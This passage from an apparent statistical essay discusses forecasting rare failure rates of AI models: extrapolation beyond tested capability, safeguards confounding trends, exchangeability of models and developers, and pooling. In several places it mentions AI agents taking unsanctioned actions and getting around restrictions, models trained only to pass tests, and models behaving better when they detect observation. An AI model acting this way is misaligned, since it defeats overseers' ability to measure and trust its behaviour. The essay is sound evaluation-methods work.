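Leaving out models at random mostly tests interpolation. In the eight-model example, a model left out at 147 still has neighbours at 145 and 149. The typical leave-one-out error in the log rate, averaged over the eight models, is 0.82, a factor of 2.3, but at 167 the typical error is 1.27, a factor of 3.6, even if the straight line is correct. With a random hold-out, the analyst can also use later models to predict earlier ones, which is impossible for a model that is not yet out.

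A forward-in-time test reproduces the real task:

1. Sort the models by release date.
2. Fit the regression to those available before a cut-off date, including any choice of covariates and curve.
3. Predict the models released afterwards, and record how often the intervals contain the actual rates.
4. Move the cut-off forward and repeat.

A test of the method should extrapolate as far as the intended forecast, which goes 12 points, from 155 to 167. To extrapolate that far with the eight models, the analyst would have to fit the line to the first two and predict the eighth.

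*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) sorts 84 models into thirds by release date and predicts the newest third's remaining scores after revealing a few for each model. Prediction is easier after training on the middle third, which is closer in release date, than on the oldest.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) test predictions on thousands of open models. They estimate the score that only 2% of models should exceed for a given amount of training compute, then check it on models from the next quarter. On four of six benchmarks, the share of models below the predicted limit stays within two percentage points of the intended 98%. A two-point shortfall would mean that 4% of models exceed the limit, twice as many as intended. On hard mathematics, the limit kept rising, so the earliest fit was too low.

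These tests use newer models, but only within the range of compute that the earlier models covered. They therefore show whether an old relationship still holds at that scale, but they don't test it on larger models.

Trends in cyber capability underpredicted two new models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cyber tasks that a model can complete with an 80% success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. These rates imply growth over a year by factors of 2.8 and 5.9. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" both trends.

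Leaving out models one at a time had not revealed the problem, because removing any single model changed the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI fitted the curve to past results and states that it is not a prediction, so anyone who used it to predict is responsible for the failure. The size of the miss is uncertain because the two models completed nearly all of the longest tasks and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI considers it unclear whether the two models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

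### Shapes that agree on the old models

A log-linear regression assumes that each extra point of capability changes the failure rate by the same percentage. Other curves can fit the eight models about as well. In the table, the second curve levels off towards 0.5%, as it might if the scorer wrongly marks one safe answer in 200 as a failure. The last two follow the log-linear curve up to a capability score of 155 and then change direction.

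| Shape | Rate at 148 | Rate at 155 | Rate at 167 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.30% |
| Saturating, with a floor of 0.5% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.59% |
| Piecewise, level above 155 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Piecewise, rising above 155 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 3.3% |

With s = 0.7, individual models typically differ from the curve by a factor of two, so nobody could detect the difference between 1.8% and 2.0%. The two piecewise curves are identical to the log-linear curve over the range of the data.

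The interval from the eight models, 0.014% to 6.8%, happens to include all four forecasts. With ten models at each position, it would run from 0.065% to 1.4% and exclude the rising curve's forecast. Adding models from the old range narrows the interval but adds no evidence about what happens above 155.

Thresholds are plausible for AI models because some failures require a skill. A model that cannot operate a payment system cannot misuse one, so its clean record gives no information about how often a successor that can operate one will misuse it. Engineers have a similar model of ageing, in which the failure rate is constant up to an unknown age and then rises. They can estimate that age only if some components have passed it.

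Tests on past data give limited guidance on which curve to use. In the forward tests by Zhang, Jin and their co-authors, a saturating S-curve had an average calibration error of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for a more flexible spline, 2.8 for separate averages in bands of compute and 3.6 for a constant. The S-curve is a reasonable default for benchmark scores, which cannot exceed 100%, but the first three errors are close. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple family of curves fits all tasks. Its neural network has a mean error of 2.0 percentage points over 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves. The network also uses the model's own accuracy earlier in training, which an outside evaluator rarely has.

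### Safeguards that rise with capability

Even a curve that fits well can mislead if developers strengthen safeguards as models become more capable. Suppose that with fixed safeguards the log failure rate would rise by 0.05 per point of capability, but that stronger safeguards have lowered it by 0.15 per point. The regression estimates only the net slope of −0.10. If the developer then releases a model with a capability score of 167 but the safeguards of a model at 155, its failure rate will be about 1.8%, six times the forecast of 0.30%.

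Adding a safeguard score as a second covariate helps only if it varies enough independently of capability in the data. If the two have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each slope is 3.2 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. Testing the same models with and without a safeguard is more informative because it measures the safeguard's effect directly. Evaluators can do this for a filter that the developer can switch off, but refusal training is harder to remove cleanly.

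The net slope is still useful if the developer keeps strengthening safeguards at the same pace as before. The forecast then depends on that policy as well as on the model, so an evaluator should state that assumption with the forecast.

### What a prior on the slope can repair

With eight models, the slope has a standard error of 0.054 per point. If engineers or earlier studies justify a prior centred near the fitted slope with a standard deviation of 0.03, the factor at 167 falls from 22 to about 9. Such a prior prevents two or three odd models from producing an absurd forecast. A regression on models from several developers can apply the same idea by giving each developer its own slope and drawing the slopes from a common population.

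This prior would carry 76% of the weight in the combined estimate, so if its centre is 0.1 too low, the forecast at 167 falls by a further factor of about 4, but the stated interval gets no wider. The prior also does not address confounding, because being more certain of the net slope does not help an analyst separate the effect of capability from that of safeguards.

A prior on the old slope also doesn't allow for a bend. The analyst can allow for one by adding a change in slope above 155 and giving that change its own prior. If the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 per point, the factor at 167 rises from 22 to about 70. The eight models contain no information about this standard deviation, so the extra width comes entirely from the analyst's judgement. This still represents the uncertainty better than fixing the change at zero, which treats the slope as certain to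 stay the same.

The new model's own runs soon outweigh a forecast this uncertain. The forecast at 167 carries about as much weight as 0.6 failures. If the model then fails 3 of 300 independent runs, a raw rate of 1%, the forecast of 0.30% lowers the estimate only to about 0.8%. Bowyer and colleagues found something similar for benchmark scores. The most accurate method for the strongest models corrected the method's own predictions using a random sample of the new model's answers, though it did worse than other methods on models like the old ones.

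A very rare failure may not appear even in several hundred runs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger one on the same model, instead of extrapolating across models. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer and use the ten riskiest to forecast the risk of the worst query in the larger set. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method needs access to the finished model and assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

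## Whether AI models and developers can be treated as exchangeable

Regressing failure rates on capability still requires assuming that AI models of equal capability are exchangeable, because the regression pools the differences that capability doesn't explain. Without that assumption, or a weaker version of it, older models' records can't be used to estimate a new model's failure rate.

The case for pooling is reasonable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all use the transformer architecture, were trained on text from the public internet, and were fine-tuned on human feedback. Analysts already pool less similar units, such as the ten pump systems at Farley 1, and units don't have to be alike to be exchangeable.

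But AI evaluators know much more about their units than anyone working from the list of unnamed German plants. They know who built each AI model, when it was released and often which earlier model it was based on.

### Shared mistakes are not shared failure rates

Two AI models can make the same mistakes and still have very different failure rates. Shared mistakes also cause a separate problem for pooling, because Kaplan's procedure assumes that a unit's count depends only on its own rate (CI.2 in Bunea's notation). If every model takes the same test and the evaluator happens to choose unusually hard prompts, all the counts rise together. Adding more models doesn't average out this increase, but a regression with an effect for each task can account for it.

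*The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares three models' forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions. Their errors correlate at 0.74 to 0.82. With a correlation of 0.78, averaging three models removes about as much error as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because each model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, however their developers had trained them.

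*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looks at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Pairs often chose the same wrong answer, especially if they shared a developer or an architecture, were similar in size, or were both accurate. Two related Llama models agreed on 97% of such questions. Because the analysis covers only questions that both models got wrong, it does not measure how often either one fails.

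In *Manifold of Failure*, the closest evidence on safety failures, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) searched five models for types of prompt that lead to unsafe answers. For each pair of models, 48% to 69% of the types found in either model were found in both. The three Anthropic models overlapped no more with one another than with the other two. The result concerns which types of prompt make models fail, not how often they fail, and five models are too few to rule out a developer effect.

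The highest correlations between models come from a task that has little to do with failure. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to guess regression coefficients. The two models' average guesses correlated at 0.985 on Californian housing data and 0.991 on a test with randomly drawn coefficients. Most of the shared error on the housing data arose because both models gave each variable's effect on its own, when they had been asked for its effect with the other variables held fixed. After Zou and Liu removed this component, the correlations between models' errors fell from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78. Models from different developers could likewise fail together on an ambiguous safety scenario because they all misread it the same way.

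### Lineage and distillation

A model and its fine-tuned copy are not independent draws from a population. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests for such relationships by comparing two models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, the tests identified all 69 related pairs, even though one of the fine-tuned models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. Twelve of the 21 models are fine-tunes of Llama 2, so the list has at most ten separate origins.

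The tests count two models as independent if their training started from separate random weights. Two models trained on identical data can therefore count as independent, and so can a model and one distilled from it (trained on its outputs). The tests also need access to the weights, which most leading developers do not release.

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) compare outputs instead. They gave 32 open models 250 factual prompts and recorded the 20 words or word fragments that each model ranked most likely to come next. The table shows the average overlap between pairs of models, after a correction for shared vocabulary.

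| Relationship | Pairs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separate weights | 3 | 0.35 |
| Model and the base it was fine-tuned from | 3 | 0.33 |
| Same family, different size | 36 | 0.28 |
| Same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.17 |

Models with the same training data but separate weights overlap as much as a fine-tuned model and its base do, so a list of models that all pass the weight tests may still contain closely related models.

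The evidence on distillation is weaker. Wu and colleagues include five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The 14-billion-parameter student overlapped most with the 32-billion-parameter student, with an uncorrected overlap of 0.47, compared with 0.46 for its own base model. A shared teacher may make students more alike, but the difference is tiny and both students' base models belong to the Qwen family.

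This gives an evaluator a reason to expect related models to have related failure rates, and so to group them before pooling, though none of it measures those rates.

### Thirty models from five developers

The simplest grouping is by developer. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the variance between models that comes from differences between developers. If n models come in equal groups of k, the formula for repeated runs of one task also gives their effective sample size for estimating the population centre:

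n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If 30 models are split equally among five developers, k is 6. With ρ at 0.5, the 30 models give as much information as 30/3.5, or about nine, independent ones. The equivalent number would be 20 if ρ were 0.1 and between five and six if ρ were 0.9. Adding more models from the same five developers could not raise it above 5/ρ, which is ten when ρ is 0.5. Unequal groups lower it. If the developers had 14, 8, 4, 2 and 2 models, a simple average over all 30 would give as much information as about six independent models, again with ρ at 0.5. The value of 0.5 is an illustration, since the studies above do not estimate ρ for failure rates.

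A nested model includes both levels. For model i from developer j, with x failures in n runs,

xᵢⱼ ~ Binomial(nᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ)

logit(pᵢⱼ) = β + dⱼ + mᵢⱼ

dⱼ ~ N(0, τ_d²),  mᵢⱼ ~ N(0, τ_m²)

Here dⱼ is the developer's effect, mᵢⱼ is the model's own effect, and ρ = τ_d² / (τ_d² + τ_m²). Developers must be exchangeable with one another, and models must be exchangeable within each developer, but models from different developers need not be exchangeable.

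Suppose both variances are 0.5 and the analyst knows them. For a rare failure, the 30 records carry about as much weight as 1.7 failures in the estimate for a seventh model from one of the five developers, and about as much as 0.9 failures in the estimate for the first model from a sixth developer.

The analyst has to estimate both variances, but only the one between models of the same developer can be estimated precisely. Even if the 30 failure rates were known exactly and both estimates equalled the true values, the usual 95% interval would run from 0.55 to 0.98 for τ_m and from 0.36 to 2.2 for τ_d. A developer at the 95th percentile has about 3 times the odds of failure of one at the 5th if τ_d is 0.36, and about 1,300 times the odds if it is 2.2. The interval for τ_d is so wide because there are only five developers to compare. Testing a thousand models from each would narrow it only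 to 0.42 to 2.0, whereas testing about seven models from each of 33 developers would narrow it to 0.55 to 0.96.

Zou and Liu ran a simulation with only two groups. When their hierarchical model estimated the spread between groups, its 90% intervals contained the true value between 68% and 86% of the time. When they gave the model the true spread, the intervals contained the true value 90% of the time.

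### Release dates and missing models

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) fits a nested model of this kind to 241 AI models from 33 developers. The outcome is each AI model's answer when asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. These answers are stated opinions, not failures, so their spread can't substitute for a spread of failure rates.

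The survey does reveal a problem that could also arise in a failure-rate analysis. Newer models gave about the same answers on average as older ones, but agreed more closely with each other. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points for models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 points for those released from then on. An analyst who checked only for a trend in the average would have pooled old and new models and overstated the spread among the new ones. Adding release date to the regression fixes this only if the regression lets the spread vary with date, as well as the average.

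Developers also replace AI models much faster than utilities replace nuclear plants, which operate side by side for decades. Half of Kauk's models were less than about eight months old at the time of the survey. Developers may replace a generation of models before an evaluator has long records for it.

Kauk took the models from the catalogue of one commercial service, which leaves out models that developers withdrew or never released. Such selection can bias a population of failure rates. Suppose models in development have a median failure rate of 1% and a between-model standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, and developers release only those with rates below 2%. The 95th percentile of the failure rate is then 5.2% for all models but 1.8% for released ones. An evaluator who used released models to forecast an unreleased one would underestimate the 95th percentile by a factor of almost three.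 The bias goes the other way if evaluators test mainly models that have already caused concern. A national reactor fleet is easier to list in full, and a plant with a bad record usually remains on the list.

### Models that change after release

When engineers replace pumps or revise procedures, the maintenance log usually records the date. A developer can change a model's fine-tuning, instructions or filters without telling outside evaluators. Several companies may also host the same model. In Kauk's survey, the answers for 60 of the 241 models came from more than one hosting company.

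Tests often can't show whether such a change altered a low failure rate. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. In 2,000 runs each, both the original and the fine-tuned model would typically show no failures. That result puts a 95% upper limit of 0.15% on each rate, so one rate could be a hundred times the other. It took roughly 350,000 runs to confirm that fine-tuning had made the failure rarer.

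Their method, ALE, needs far fewer. It exaggerates the difference between the two versions until failures are common, measures the failure rate there, and extrapolates back. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured value. But ALE requires both versions and their full word-by-word probabilities, which developers have and outside evaluators of closed models usually lack.

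An evaluator without that access can treat the updated model as a new unit whose log failure rate differs from the old one's by a random amount with standard deviation σ. The old version's record then counts for at most 1/σ² failures in the new estimate, however long that record is. If σ = 0.5, there is a 90% probability that the failure rate changes by a factor of no more than about 2.3 in either direction, and the old record counts for at most four failures.

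### Runs that are not comparable

An hour of operation is roughly the same unit of exposure at two plants if the pumps do the same job, but a run of an AI model is not a fixed unit because the chance of failure depends on the prompt. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models produce more than 20,000 tokens or repeat themselves almost without end. These failures waste computing resources but are not dangerous in themselves. The prompts are artificial strings built from the vocabulary of a chosen language model, so choosing a different model changes the distribution of prompts.

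For one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, the estimated chance of an overlong answer was 54.5% under one distribution and 0.93% under another. This 59-fold difference is the largest in Eshra and colleagues' tables, though they describe such shifts as up to two orders of magnitude.

A single effect for each test would not correct for this, because the prompts affect models differently. Qwen3.8-27B gave overlong answers 55 times as often as Nemotron-3.5-Lightning under one prompt distribution and 13 times as often under another. A pooled analysis of several tests needs a separate effect for each combination of model and test, and it can estimate those effects only if each test covers several models.

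Using the same prompts for every model makes their failure rates comparable, but the rates can still differ widely. On one shared distribution of prompts, the rates for ten open models ranged from 0.13% to 100%. The logarithms of these rates have a standard deviation of about 2, so in the estimate for a new model, the other models' records would carry only about as much weight as a quarter of an observed failure. Pooling would therefore do little harm here but would add almost no information.

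Safety filters also make exposure harder to define. When Eshra and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's filter blocked 73% of the prompts. The estimated rate of overlong answers at high reasoning effort was about 3 in 10,000 prompts, but it would be nearly four times as high if only prompts that passed the filter counted as exposure. Both rates are valid, the first for the model with its filter and the second for the model alone.

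### The agent runs of July 2026

Unsanctioned actions by AI agents, meaning steps nobody authorised, are harder to count than overlong answers. The UK AI Security Institute's agent tests of July 2026 reportedly included 122 runs, with 17 unsanctioned actions by one model and 2 by another. Calculating each model's rate also requires the number of runs it had. If each had 61 runs, the rates would be 0.28 and 0.03 actions per run. If the first had 100 runs and the second had 22, the rates would be 0.17 and 0.09, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

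Actions within a run are also unlikely to be independent. An agent that gets around one restriction may take several more unsanctioned steps to finish the same plan. Suppose the runs were split evenly. If all 19 actions were independent, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 2 would happen by chance less than 0.1% of the time. But if the 17 actions came from four runs and the 2 from a single run, the comparison would be 4 runs in 61 against 1 in 61, and a difference at least that large would happen by chance 36% of the time. It is safer to count the runs with at least one unsanctioned action, and evaluators could publish that count for each model along with the total number of runs.

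Pooling adds little even in the most favourable case, with an even split and independent actions. A gamma population matched to the two counts carries about as much weight as six runs, and moves the estimates only from 0.28 to 0.27 and from 0.03 to 0.04 actions per run. For a third model, the same population gives a 90% range from 0.005 to 0.5. That range treats the fitted spread as known, but with two models the 95% interval for the between-unit standard deviation on the log scale runs from 0.7 to 48. An evaluator could use the data to show that these two models differ, but not to predict the rate for another model.

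### Pocock's conditions for AI tests

Pocock's conditions for using historical controls in clinical trials make a useful checklist for an evaluator who wants to borrow from older models.

| Condition in a trial | Counterpart in an AI test | Can an evaluator meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same treatment | Same tools, instructions and filters | Yes, in its own tests |
| Recent study with the same eligibility rules | Same tasks, run within a few months | Yes, if the older models are still available |
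| Same methods of evaluation | Same scorer and number of attempts | Yes |
| Similar patients | Similar capability, lineage and safety training | Partly, by selection or regression |
| Same organisation | Same evaluation team | Yes, for its own records |
| No other reason to expect a difference | No new training aimed at the tested behaviour | Rarely |

An evaluator that reruns older models alongside the new one can meet four of the six conditions. Results collected from developers' own reports would probably fail most of them. The other two conditions, that the models are similar and that there is no other reason for a difference, depend on the models themselves, so better test design can't guarantee them. Developers release new models because they differ from the old ones, and they often train against failures that earlier tests revealed. This training may lower the failure rate, or it may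 only teach the model to pass the test.

### Choosing the unit

The strength of the case for pooling also depends on what the evaluator counts as a unit.

| Unit | Question it can answer | Main obstacle to pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Do some companies produce safer models than others? | There are few developers, and their practices change |
| Model | How does this model behave across different uses? | Many models share a lineage |
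| Model with scaffold | Is this particular system fit to deploy? | Systems built on one model share its faults |
| Deployment | How many incidents should this operator expect? | Operators seldom publish usage and incident records |

The closest counterpart to a nuclear plant is a deployment, meaning a model in service with its scaffold, filters and users. Like a plant, it has an operator, a log and a natural measure of exposure, such as the number of conversations or tasks. Pooling many deployments of one model can show how much operators differ but not how much models differ, just as records from twenty plants of one design can't show how another design would perform.

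For most safety tests, the model is the best unit, with the developer as a level above it. Ranking companies by treating developers as the units is hard to defend, because a population of only five developers contributes so little information. The developer level is still useful in the nested model because it prevents thirty related AI models from counting as thirty independent ones.

Pooling is easiest to defend when one evaluator gives models of similar age and capability the same tasks in the same scaffold, and when failures are common enough for each model's own data to show whether it differs from the others. Ordinary coding errors and refusals of standard harmful requests can meet these conditions. Pooling can then estimate the typical failure rate of current models and improve the estimate for a model with few runs. It is also reasonable for a new size or version within a family, if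 the evaluator discounts the earlier records to allow for changes in training.

The case for exchangeability is weak for rare and severe failures of a model more capable than any on record, and for the first model from a new developer. It is also weak for tests that models may recognise as tests. If all the models behave better under observation, every count will be too low, and pooling will make the low estimate look more certain. Zou and Liu make a similar point about elicited values, where no way of combining the models' answers can remove an error they all share. An evaluator would need evidence from outside the test, such as incident records from use.
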